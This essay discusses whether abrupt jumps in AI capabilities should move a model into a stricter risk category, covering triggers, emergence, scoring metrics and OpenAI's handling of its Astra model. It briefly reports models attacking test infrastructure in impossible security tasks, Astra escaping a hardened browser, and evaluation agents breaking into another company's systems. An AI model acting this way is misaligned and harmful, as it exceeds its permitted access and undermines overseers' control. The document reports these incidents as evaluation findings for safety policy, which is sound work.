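# Should an abrupt jump in an AI model's capabilities change its risk category?

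## Risk categories, triggers and the argument for reclassification

A risk category is a class in a law or an AI developer's safety framework that determines which safeguards and duties apply to a model. Reclassification means moving a model, or its successor, into a different category. This normally happens because someone finds that the model can do something dangerous that earlier models could not.

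Some abilities of AI models have seemed to appear suddenly, with little sign of them in the results of earlier models. An abrupt jump is a rise in a measured capability that is much larger than the earlier trend predicted. Whether a jump is a reason to reclassify a model, apart from what the model can now do, depends partly on how developers make and measure these models and partly on what risk categories are for.

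### Building and measuring a model

The models in question are large language models, neural networks that produce text and code and, with suitable software, take actions on a computer. Developers build them in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, the network processes a passage of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The training program then adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the true next token more probable. Nobody has to label the text by hand, because it already contains the right answers. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) report in their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* that modern models are trained on trillions of tokens and that the largest have over a trillion parameters.

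Nobody specifies which abilities a model will gain from training. Grammar, factual knowledge and programming skill all come from training on the single task of prediction. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes the field's many other techniques as mostly ways of harnessing the intelligence that this simpler and less interpretable process produces. Developers therefore learn what a new model can do largely by testing it after training.

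The second stage is reinforcement learning, which usually follows some further training on worked examples. The model now produces whole answers, each answer receives a reward, and training makes highly rewarded answers more likely. The reward may come from a second model that imitates human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of whether the solution is correct or the code runs. In one common method, as van Duijn and colleagues explain, the model attempts the same problem several times and each attempt receives a reward based on how it compares with the others. In this stage, models learn to solve science problems, write code and behave as assistants, according to Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

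A model's scale is the number of parameters, the amount of training data, and the compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. When most progress came from larger pretraining runs, prediction error fell fairly smoothly as these quantities grew, and regulators could use compute to roughly estimate what a model would be able to do.

The usual name for that prediction error is pretraining loss. For a text of N tokens it is

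L = −(1/N) × the sum of ln P(token | all earlier tokens),

where P is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is the exponential of this number. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in four would have a loss of ln 4, about 1.39, and a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing blindly among four equally likely tokens. Lower is better for both.

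Loss rewards well-judged confidence as well as correct answers, so it can rank two models differently from a count of correct answers. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) analyses this mathematically. As an invented example, suppose each question has only two possible answers. One model picks the right answer nine times in ten and is always 60% confident in its pick. Another picks the right answer only eight times in ten and is always 80% confident. The second model is less accurate but has the lower loss, 0.50 against 0.55.

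People usually want to know whether a model can do a certain job, and they use benchmarks to find out. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as the percentage of questions a model gets right or the percentage it solves at least once in ten attempts. The score depends on both the model and elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, fine-tuning and computing time that testers used to bring out its abilities. A score can also mislead because of contamination, which occurs when the test questions, or close copies, were in the training data. When OpenAI's model Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known security flaws into working attacks, the company worried about contamination and built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become known more recently. Researchers also combine many benchmarks into one capability index so that they can compare models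 over a longer period than any single benchmark remains useful.

Models with similar pretraining loss can differ widely in capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, as Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Pretraining loss describes a model before reinforcement learning begins, so tracking it alone would have shown almost no difference between the two.

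### What a risk category does

Astra is also the clearest recent case of a model moving into a stricter class. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, quotes the definitions. OpenAI must have strong safeguards in place before it deploys a High model, and suitable security while it develops one. For a Critical model, safeguards against severe harm must already be working during development, whether or not the company plans a release. A model counts as Critical in cybersecurity if, for instance, it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them without human help.

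OpenAI had assessed its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol as High. On August 7, 2026, after a few days of internal testing, the company announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, which was still in development. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company immediately isolated its testing environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and strengthened the protection of the model's weights, the file of parameters a thief would need to steal. It also paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new security requirements, began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including during training, and said it would bring in government agencies and outside safety organisations to test it.

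The firm classification came on September 1, with OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). By then Astra had, in tests that experts led, broken out of a hardened browser and run commands on the computer underneath. Release followed two days later, as OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records, with the most advanced cybersecurity functions open only to a small group of testers at first. Ordinary users bore some of the cost: Axios, in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), reported the company's warning that the new safeguards might slow or stop legitimate tasks, some of them unrelated to security. (OpenAI also paused some of its frontier training for two weeks that summer, but it did so because agents in a security evaluation had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Astra was not involved.)

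OpenAI acted on its doubts nearly four weeks before it was prepared to say that the model met the definition. It described Astra as a significant advance on GPT-5.6 Sol, but the size of the advance is not part of the written definition, so a model that had gradually reached the same ability over ten releases would have been placed in the same class.

### Four kinds of trigger

A trigger is the observable condition that starts a reassessment, a reclassification or a new safeguard. Astra's was a level trigger, which depends on the model reaching a described capability. An input trigger depends on what went into the model, normally compute, and the European Union's AI Act relies partly on one. Input triggers are convenient because a developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will use before the run begins, when there is no model to test.

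A jump trigger depends on the gap between a model's result and what the earlier trend predicted, so somebody has to forecast the result and decide how large a gap counts as a jump.

A rate trigger depends on the speed of progress across many models. OpenAI's recent loss figures show how a change in that speed differs from a jump. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to figures for 13 models. Loss (the logarithm of perplexity) fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, seven times as fast. This is a trend break, a lasting change of pace, and it could have happened without any one model differing much from those just before and after it.

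Some of the evidence for a rate trigger is available only inside the company. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing, among other things, how much AI research AI performs, because people outside cannot otherwise see it. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), outside evaluators with privileged access could state their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers.

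The four triggers can give different results. In an invented example, a developer releases a model every six months, and the last three scored 100, 105 and 110 on an index of dangerous capability. The stricter category begins at 130. If the next model scores 125, it has gained three times what the trend predicted, so a jump trigger fires but a level trigger does not. If scores instead keep rising by five points per release, the model that reaches 130 sets off the level trigger without any release having departed from the trend. If the five-point gains start to come every two months, a rate trigger fires even though no single gain is unusual. An input trigger may fire in any of these cases or in none, because it doesn't depend on scores.

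If the next model jumps straight to 135, it meets both the jump trigger and the level trigger, so it hardly matters which rule the developer adopted. In practice, the dispute is mostly about the model at 125.

A limit on pretraining loss fits this scheme only partly. It is a kind of level trigger, because it depends on a result of training, but loss measures general predictive skill rather than any particular danger.

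### The argument for reclassification and its main rival

The case for treating a jump as a trigger has four premises:

1. Abrupt jumps really occur.
2. A jump shows that the model has become a different kind of system, or at least that the old safety evidence no longer covers it.
3. Oversight should follow such changes.
4. Existing triggers would miss them, or would act too late.

The conclusion is that an abrupt jump should trigger reclassification.

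Pachocki comes close to this argument's premise and conclusion. In a passage that Davidmanheim (2026) quotes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities once OpenAI's models reach a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, a perplexity of roughly two. Pachocki does not know what these capabilities will be, and adds that "we may not be testing for them today". Pachocki therefore expects to be surprised by what the new abilities are, but predicts roughly the loss at which they will appear. Rather than a jump trigger, Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, set partly by perplexity, and not to cross them until people can better understand and monitor what the models do.

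The argument for reclassification depends mostly on its premise about safety evidence, which has a stronger and a weaker version. The stronger version is that the model has become a different kind of system, which would need support from evidence about what happens inside the network. The weaker version, that results from an earlier model are a poor guide to a later one, is easy to believe. OpenAI tested whether its models, given very hard or impossible security tasks, would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of doing the work. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to in 56% of the tests, while the newer model, Astra, never did. OpenAI credits its alignment training for the improvement, so the figures do not show that greater capability changed the behaviour. They do show that applying the old figure to the new model would have been badly wrong, and such an error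 would be more dangerous if the newer model behaved worse.

But stale evidence is first a reason to gather fresh evidence. Reassessing a model is a much smaller step than reclassifying it. To justify reclassification, the argument needs an extra rule that a model whose safety evidence has lapsed should be treated as belonging to the stricter class until tests clear it. OpenAI's August 7 decision worked somewhat like that, but strong results on the dangerous ability itself prompted it, and those are much better grounds than a departure from trend.

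The least controversial part of the argument is that oversight should follow real changes in risk. Whether existing triggers would miss a jump depends on the trigger. One that relied on pretraining loss alone would have missed the difference between GPT-4o and o3. A level trigger did catch Astra before release, but a little late for a category whose safeguards are supposed to apply during development. The model already had its abilities when the tests revealed them, and some of the internal work then under way fell short of the security that OpenAI now thought necessary.

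The main rival view is that only the level of dangerous capability matters, however the model came to have it. Two models that can both break into a hardened operating system are equally useful to a criminal, whether or not their developers expected that ability. Current practice leans heavily towards this view. In December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with published safety frameworks and found capability thresholds in nine of them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also describes frameworks in which developers name in advance the capabilities that would pose intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards.

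Defenders of this view can respond to jumps by testing more often when progress is uneven, or by widening the safety margin, which is the gap between the score at which a developer acts and the score at which danger is thought to begin. But they deny that a surprise should count for anything further once the model's level is known. In the invented example, they would leave the model at 125 in its current category.

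I think the phrase "once the level is known" is where the two sides really part.

The reliability of a level depends on the tests used to assign it. If evaluators have tested for the dangerous abilities and elicited them fully, they learn nothing new about those abilities from the jump to 125. If they have not, the surprise is evidence about abilities that nobody has yet measured, and the score of 125 may be too low.

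## What counts as an abrupt jump

The debate about sudden abilities took shape in 2022, when developers improved language models mostly by making them larger, and the largest were far weaker than today's. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of cases and defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Later writers usually start from this definition.

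One of their examples is a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. The smaller models in OpenAI's GPT-3 family scored close to zero. Scores first rose clearly above that at about 2 × 10²² training operations, in a model with 13 billion parameters. In Google's LaMDA family the rise came at about 10²³ operations and 68 billion parameters, so there was no single scale at which arithmetic appeared. (Leading models have long since mastered such sums.)

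Under this definition, a jump is both sharp and unpredictable. Performance stays near chance over a wide range of scale and then rises over a narrow one, and extrapolating from smaller models would not have predicted the rise. One example is a test called Word in Context, on which even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance. GPT-3's developers suspected that the network's design or training objective was the cause, but Google's PaLM, which kept the same basic design and used about eight times the compute, later scored above chance.

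Wei and colleagues treat unpredictability as a consequence of sharpness, but either can occur without the other. The first intercontinental missile, in 1957, raised the speed at which a weapon could cross the Atlantic by about 500 years' worth of earlier progress. Yet anyone following the speed and range of rockets could plausibly have seen it coming, according to AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress in history*, part of a research group's study of past technologies. Conversely, a score that creeps up by a few points per model is a surprise if everyone expected it to stay flat. Sharpness is a property of the curve, whereas predictability also depends on the forecaster's data and method. (Complexity science, from which the word "emergence" comes, requires no abruptness at all, as Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, point out.)

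In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) explained how a model can improve suddenly at a task even though pretraining loss falls smoothly. Loss is averaged over a wide variety of text, so performance on one task can change quickly while the average barely moves. They compared this to the weather, which is harder to predict for one day than for a season. For example, GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit addition right less than 1% of the time, while the 13-billion-parameter model got it right 8% of the time and the 175-billion-parameter model 80%. Wei and colleagues say this ability first appears in the 13-billion-parameter model, although most of the improvement came between that model and the 175-billion-parameter one.

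BIG-bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tests from the same period, came with a formula for sharpness, which Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, also use. It takes the scores of a family of models in order of size:

breakthroughness = range of the scores / √(median of the squared steps between neighbouring scores),

with a minus sign if the best score comes before the worst. Suppose six models score 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 60. The range is 60 and the median step is 2, so the result is 30. Six models that climb evenly from 0 to 60 in steps of 12 get only 5. The median makes the formula sensitive to a single leap, because one huge step hardly affects it. A companion measure, linearity, uses the mean of the squared steps instead and gives the leaping family 2.6 and the even one 5.

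The formula contains no forecast, so it measures only sharpness. Its result also depends on how many models were trained. If four more models had scored at equal intervals between 8 and 60, the median step would have been 10.4 and the breakthroughness would have fallen from 30 to under 6, even with the original six scores unchanged.

### Sudden along which axis?

All these examples plot performance against model size or training compute, but the same results can look different when plotted against something else. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) plots performance on BIG-bench tasks against the model's perplexity on held-out text. Performance on six "breakthrough" tasks climbed steeply once perplexity fell below 8, and models of different sizes followed much the same path. Larger models differed from smaller ones mainly in how far along that path they got. Plotting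 performance against training steps can also show a single model changing suddenly partway through a run.

Calendar time matters more to anyone preparing safeguards. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) plots data showing that training compute has grown tenfold about every 1.2 years since 2017, when the Transformer, the network design behind current language models, was introduced. At that pace, the roughly thirteenfold increase in compute from the 13-billion-parameter to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 model would take about 16 months. But OpenAI described the whole GPT-3 family in one paper in 2020, so the public got all of the improvement on the same day.

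GPT-3 also had ten times as many parameters as the previous largest language model, introduced by Microsoft only a few months earlier. Commenters on *a prior for technological discontinuities*, a post by the researcher Nuño Sempere, disagreed about whether that made it a discontinuity. One argued that GPT-3 followed a known scaling law, so any jump would have been in spending, not technology. That distinction is reasonable for someone studying how technology advances, but less helpful to a regulator, because an unexpectedly large budget can produce an unexpectedly capable model.

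Finally, results can be compared from one release to the next. Risk categories normally follow this axis because they apply to particular models, but the intervals between releases are uneven. If capability rises by 15 points a year, a developer that releases once a year shows steps of 15 points, and one that releases every two months shows steps of 2.5. A rule based only on the difference between releases would penalise the slower schedule, even though capability is rising at the same rate.

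### Why a steep curve can look like a step

Plots of emergent abilities usually have a logarithmic horizontal axis, on which equal distances multiply the model's size by the same factor. If accuracy rises by half a percentage point for every billion parameters, models with 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters score 0.5%, 5% and 50%. These scores form a straight line on an ordinary axis, but on a logarithmic one they look flat at first and then rise sharply.

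Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, replies that the arithmetic result still shows a spike on a linear axis, and that a logarithmic axis suits the way developers actually scale. PaLM's sizes, for instance, increase roughly eightfold at each step, from 8 to 62 to 540 billion parameters. The reply is reasonable but limited. If the next model will be eight times larger, the important question is how much eightfold growth will change, however the results are plotted.

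Large gaps between models cause more trouble. Suppose a task's success rate follows an S-curve in compute,

success rate = 1 / (1 + e^(−4(x − m))),

where x is the base-10 logarithm of compute and m is the point at which the model succeeds half the time. Three models, each with ten times the compute of the one before, might score 0.2%, 12% and 88%, much like GPT-3 on addition. Testing a model at every doubling from the second one onwards would give 12%, 31%, 60% and 83%. The curve is still steep, but there is no break in it.

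Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, pooled nearly a hundred public models from many families, because a single open family typically contains only three to five sizes, too few to trace how ability changes with compute. Families also differ in how efficiently they turn compute into ability, so the researchers compared models by their scores on standard benchmarks instead. They then fitted S-curves relating those scores to performance on harder tasks. Several supposedly emergent abilities followed smooth curves, which they could predict from models weaker than the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2.

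Wei had already conceded that densely spaced models might give a smooth curve, but argued that this would not make emergence predictable, because the flat early scores don't show when the rise will begin and some abilities can't be predicted even from models with half the compute. Ruan and colleagues partly answer this by forecasting from other benchmarks, on which weak models already differ. But their method needs a test for the ability being forecast, so it can't forecast abilities nobody has thought to measure, which Ganguli and colleagues considered a central problem with these models.

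Chance can also make a capability appear to jump. Zhao and colleagues trained small models hundreds of times at each size, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the training data. The models had to add numbers longer than any in the training set. At many sizes the runs fell into two groups, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed. The share of successful runs grew gradually with size, but someone who trained a single model per size could see either a steady climb or a sudden leap, depending on the seed. Developers rarely repeat a large training run, so they usually will not know whether a jump came from crossing a threshold or from chance.

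### The size of a jump in years

A difference in points means little by itself. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* converts it into time by asking how long the earlier trend would have taken to produce the same gain:

size of jump in years = (new record − last record) / earlier yearly rate − years since the last record.

In its worked example, a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been improving by 2 units a year. A new machine now reaches 800 units. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took 5, so the jump is 95 years.

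The same calculation works for a capability index. Suppose the best score had been rising by 15 points a year and a new model comes out six months after the last record. At that rate the score should rise by 7.5 points, but it rises by 17.5. The excess is 10 points, which is 10/15 of a year's progress, so the model is 8 months ahead of the trend. The same excess is a bigger jump when progress has been slower. If the trend had been 10 points a year, as it was for the invented model that went from 110 to 125, the model would be a full year ahead.

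The formula subtracts the time since the last record so that delays do not count as jumps. If three years pass without a new record and the next model delivers exactly three years of expected progress, the size of the jump is zero. A badly chosen trend can still distort the result. The steamship *Great Eastern* of 1858 was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic trend, which fits the earlier warships better. AI Impacts therefore also judged whether each jump was "robust", meaning a clear departure from a well-established trend rather than a stray point in noisy data. The formula also cannot correct a misleading score, and Schaeffer and colleagues have argued that the choice of metric creates many apparent jumps.

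The threshold has to suit the field. AI Impacts ignored jumps of less than ten years of progress and called jumps of a hundred years or more large, which is sensible for bridges and ships. Our 8-month jump would not count by that standard. For AI models, it is better to compare a jump with the time a developer needs to test a new ability and prepare safeguards, because a jump leaves less time for that work.

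### How often technologies jump

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 historical trends. Twenty had at least one jump equal to ten or more years of progress, and 15 had at least one equal to a hundred or more. Twelve, or 32%, had a jump that was both large and robust. Nuclear weapons were the extreme case, with a jump equal to about 7,000 years of progress in explosive energy per unit of weight. The researchers had looked for trends likely to contain jumps, so 32% is at most an upper bound for technology in general.

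Sempere tried to avoid that bias by going through 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list. He judged that 12 of them (24%) had seen a big discontinuity, and guessed that about four would pass AI Impacts' stricter test. The figures are rough because he relied mostly on quick reading. They suggest that large jumps are uncommon but not extremely rare.

Neither of the AI trends in the AI Impacts study contained a jump of ten years. Progress in computer chess from 1984 to 2018 was so smooth that a program four years ahead of the trend stood out. A four-year lead would be enormous among today's language models, so the choice of threshold matters a lot.

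More recent work on electronic components finds considerable unevenness on a smaller scale. M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, used 1.74 million product records to track the best available level of 29 capabilities. They counted an advance whenever that level improved by more than about 26% between successive observations. In 77.8% of cases the burst of advances lasted a single year. On average, 79.3% of the improvement over three years came in the first year, partly because each three-year window started with an advance. So a smooth long-run average can consist of steps and pauses. Knowing this is not enough to predict when the next step will come. When the researchers extended the work to 204 capabilities, adding data about products and manufacturers did not improve forecasts based only on the history of the best available level.

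### Hard cases

Whether a steep S-curve counts as a jump depends on the forecast. Take the model family that scored 12% and 31% at successive doublings of compute. A forecaster who extends a straight line expects 50% next, so the actual score of 60% is ten points above the forecast. A forecaster who correctly identifies the S-curve expects 60% and sees no jump. Forecasters have to write down their predictions before the test so that nobody can choose a curve afterwards to create or remove a surprise.

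Forecasters can still reasonably disagree about which curve to write down. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fitted an S-curve to data that METR had fitted with an exponential. The two curves gave similar projections until about July 2026, after which the S-curve levelled off, so a forecaster could have defended either one before then.

A lasting change in the rate of progress is harder to tell from a jump at first. Suppose progress doubles from 15 to 30 points a year and releases come every six months. Measured against the old trend, the first two releases at the new rate each gain 15 points instead of 7.5, a jump of six months. AI Impacts usually starts a new trend after two such surprises in a row, and from then on the formula gives zero, although capability is rising twice as fast as before. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes such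 a change in the Epoch Capabilities Index, whose leading scores went from rising about 8 points a year to about 16 after April 2024. Jumps and changes in the rate of progress often occur together. Of the 38 historical trends, 15 had a fairly sharp change in rate, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. AI Impacts presents this as a quick observation that needs checking, but it is a reason to watch the next few releases closely after any jump.

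A developer catching up with its rivals can jump by its own standards without moving the frontier. Imagine that the best model in the world scores 140, while a smaller company's last model scored 110 and its models have been gaining 10 points a year. Six months later the company releases one that scores 135. That is 20 points above its own trend, or two years of progress at its usual pace, but the best score in the world is still 140. AI Impacts uses the best known result at each date, so it would record no jump. This happens easily when leading developers are close together. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) put the top ten models within about 0.2 units on a scale where the frontier was moving by 0.55 a year, a spread of four or five months. The frontier is the right comparison for judging whether a dangerous ability is new to the world, while the company's own trend matters for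 judging whether its tests and safeguards were ready. A jump trigger therefore has to specify which it uses.

A model's score can jump without any change to the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of adding large numbers, at which models improved sharply once people prompted them to work step by step. Such gains can depend on scale. In the results that Wei and colleagues collected, asking for intermediate steps beat ordinary prompting only in models trained with about 10²³ operations or more, so a test on a small model would have made the method look useless.

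This is an abrupt jump under the definition used here, because measured capability rose far above its trend. But the gain came from better elicitation, and the old score had underestimated the model since its release. Comparing models under the same prompts and tools separates such a gain from an improvement in the model itself. It doesn't show what the models could do with better prompts, so a developer also has to retest old models when a new technique appears, even if it has no new release to assess.

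## How the choice of metric can create or hide a jump

The rule for scoring a model's answers can make gradual progress look abrupt, even if testers keep the prompts and tools the same. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that this explains many of the emergent abilities reported by other researchers. When they rescored the same outputs with smoother rules, the jumps they examined disappeared.

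### From a smooth loss to a steep score

The argument starts from pretraining loss, which falls smoothly as models grow. As a result, the probability that a model gives to the correct token,

p = e^(−loss),

rises smoothly towards 1.

Now suppose that a correct answer has L tokens (L stands for length here, not loss) and that the benchmark uses exact match, which gives a point only if every token is right. If errors in different tokens are independent,

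exact-match score ≈ p^L = e^(−L × loss).

The length of the answer multiplies the loss inside an exponential, so a small fall in loss makes a large difference to a long answer. Token edit distance is a gentler measure. It counts the tokens that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to correct the answer. If the model produces the right number of tokens,

token edit distance ≈ L × (1 − p),

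which changes in a straight line with p.

| Chance p that each token is right | Exact match, 5 tokens | Exact match, 50 tokens | Expected wrong tokens out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 33% | 0.001% | 10 |
| 0.90 | 59% | 0.5% | 5 |
| 0.95 | 77% | 8% | 2.5 |
| 0.99 | 95% | 61% | 0.5 |

Each row could be a larger model than the one above it. When 50-token answers are scored by exact match, the first two models almost always fail, the third occasionally succeeds and the fourth usually does. Over the same four models, the number of wrong tokens falls steadily, and exact-match scores on 5-token answers rise from the start. Whether the model family appears to jump therefore depends on answer length and the scoring rule.

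The formula assumes that errors in different digits are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification, because one wrong digit can make the next more likely to be wrong. But the formula roughly matches the published curves, which is all they needed.

Multiple-choice accuracy can produce a jump in another way. On a question with two options, raising the probability a model gives the correct answer from 49% to 51% raises its score from zero to one. The same change moves the Brier score, here the squared difference between that probability and 1, only from 0.26 to 0.24. If the probabilities for many questions pass 50% at about the same model size, accuracy jumps even though the probabilities rise gradually.

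### Three tests of the argument

For their first test, Schaeffer and colleagues used the four GPT-3 models that OpenAI then offered to outside programmers, which had 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in each prompt. On answers of four or five digits, exact-match accuracy stayed flat and then rose suddenly as models got larger. Token edit distance, applied to the same outputs, improved smoothly with model size. As the formulas predict, exact-match accuracy fell roughly geometrically with answer length, and edit distance grew roughly in proportion to it.

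Small test sets had made the early part of the curve look flatter than it was. A test of 100 questions cannot record a success rate between 0% and 1%. A model that is right 0.5% of the time will score zero about 60% of the time. Testers would need about 600 questions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. When the researchers generated more arithmetic problems, every model in the family scored above chance, and accuracy rose smoothly even under exact match. A score of zero on a dangerous task therefore means little unless the developer also reports the number of attempts.

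The second test was a survey of BIG-bench. Using the breakthroughness formula, the researchers found possible emergence under at most 5 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics. In a list of emergent abilities that Wei had compiled by hand, more than 92% of the cases came from two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy. That figure is weaker evidence if many BIG-bench tasks use those two metrics, since a common metric will appear often in any list. The researchers had better evidence from Google's LaMDA models, whose outputs were public. The jumps that LaMDA seemed to make under multiple-choice accuracy disappeared when the researchers rescored the same tasks with the Brier score.

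"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also warns that some jumps may appear by chance. BIG-bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families. That makes tens of thousands of combinations, and a few will probably show a jump by accident.

In the third test, the researchers deliberately created jumps in image networks, where they knew of no earlier reports of jumps. One group of networks compressed small photographs and reconstructed them. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but the share of photographs with an error below a chosen cutoff rose suddenly. In another group, which classified handwritten characters, accuracy on single characters improved steadily, but scores rose sharply under a rule that gave credit only for getting several characters right in a row.

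The image experiments show that a scoring rule alone can create a jump, but not that scoring rules created all the jumps reported in the literature. Schaeffer and colleagues write that language models may still have emergent abilities. They could not test several of the models for which others had claimed such abilities, such as PaLM, because the developers kept those models private.

### When only exact success counts

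Wei accepts that some jumps disappear under metrics that give partial credit, but argues that they still matter. Someone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591, but it is still wrong, and any rule for giving it partial credit would be arbitrary.

Schaeffer and colleagues mostly ask whether the model itself changed suddenly, while Wei mostly asks whether its usefulness did. The rescoring experiments weaken the claim that a jump reveals a different kind of system. But they don't change the level of performance the model reached, and a trigger based on performance level depends only on that.

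Wei also points to jumps that softer metrics do not remove. When models transliterated text into phonetic symbols, even the loss on the correct answer showed a large break from its earlier trend. On another task, several BIG-bench metrics that give partial credit all rose sharply at the same model size. Finally, Wei argues that a smooth substitute metric would be very valuable if it could predict exact success, but that there was no substantial evidence yet that it could.

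### Thresholds that survive a change of metric

Later experiments found more cases like Wei's. For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They tested the models on 12 benchmarks and plotted the scores against pretraining loss. Models with the same loss scored about equally well, whatever their size. On eight benchmarks, scores improved from the start. On the other four, every model did no better than guessing until its loss fell to about 2.2. Those four were MMLU (exam questions in English), C-Eval (exam questions in Chinese), and the English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

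MMLU and C-Eval are multiple-choice tests, so the threshold might have come from the scoring rule. To find out, Du and colleagues rescored both with the probability of the correct answer and with the Brier score. The threshold remained. The Brier score did improve a little before the loss reached 2.2, which could pass for early progress. But a model that always gives each of four options a probability of 25% has a Brier score of

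(1 − 0.25)² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75,

and none of the models did better than that until they crossed the threshold. They may simply have become less confident in wrong answers. A smooth Brier curve can therefore hide a real threshold, so the LaMDA result is less conclusive than it first appears.

Scores climbed gradually once the loss fell below 2.2, however, so the curves bend at the thresholds rather than jump. The 2.2 figure also applies only to this training text and tokenization, so it isn't directly comparable with the loss figures in Pachocki's proposal.

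Zhao and colleagues found a sharper division in their addition models, which fell into two groups when scored by exact match. To check whether that metric had caused the split, they also scored each answer by the model's loss on its worst token, a measure that changes continuously, and the models still fell into two groups.

The researchers then ran a similar experiment on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They randomly reset its last layers 80 times and retrained each copy on news articles, with MMLU questions making up 10% of the mixture. One group of copies scored close to zero, and the other scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. The copies split into the same two groups when measured by loss. Those near zero had failed to learn the multiple-choice format, so the groups differed at least partly in whether they could give a valid answer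 at all. This difference between models is real, but it is far less worrying than a sudden gain in knowledge of chemistry, for example.

Abilities can also jump within a single training run. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) studied Pythia, a public family of models with many saved checkpoints, at five sizes with ten random starts per size. Some abilities appeared abruptly, at points in training that varied from one start to another.

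### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

Smoothing a curve does not necessarily make it predictable. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced the calculation of a multiple-choice score step by step, using five model families and twelve benchmarks. At each step they measured how closely the result for a single question tracked training compute.

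The calculation starts with the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, out of everything it could have written. In the main example, a set of science questions, this value tracked compute closely (a correlation above 0.75) for about 90% of the questions. The next step keeps only the listed options and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. After that, the value tracked compute that closely for only about 40% of the questions. Converting the result to a Brier score made little further difference, but converting it to accuracy weakened the relationship with compute further.

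Multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast because they depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options as well as the right one. Suppose a model gives the right one of four answers a probability of 40%. If the other three get 20% each, the model answers correctly, but if one of them gets the remaining 60%, it answers wrongly. A forecast therefore has to include how the probability of each wrong option will change on each question, and these changes do not cancel out over a whole benchmark.

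The Brier score is continuous and can make a jump disappear, but it depends on the probabilities a model assigns to the wrong options as much as accuracy does. This qualifies the 2023 paper's suggestion that continuous metrics are probably better for forecasting.

Irregular results are also common. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance followed pretraining loss smoothly and predictably on only 18, or 39%. On the other 28, performance improved suddenly, got worse with scale, rose and fell, was very noisy or showed no trend. Small changes in set-up also mattered. One common-sense test gave an irregular curve in one research group's experiments and a clean one in another's, which differed in details such as the number of answer choices.

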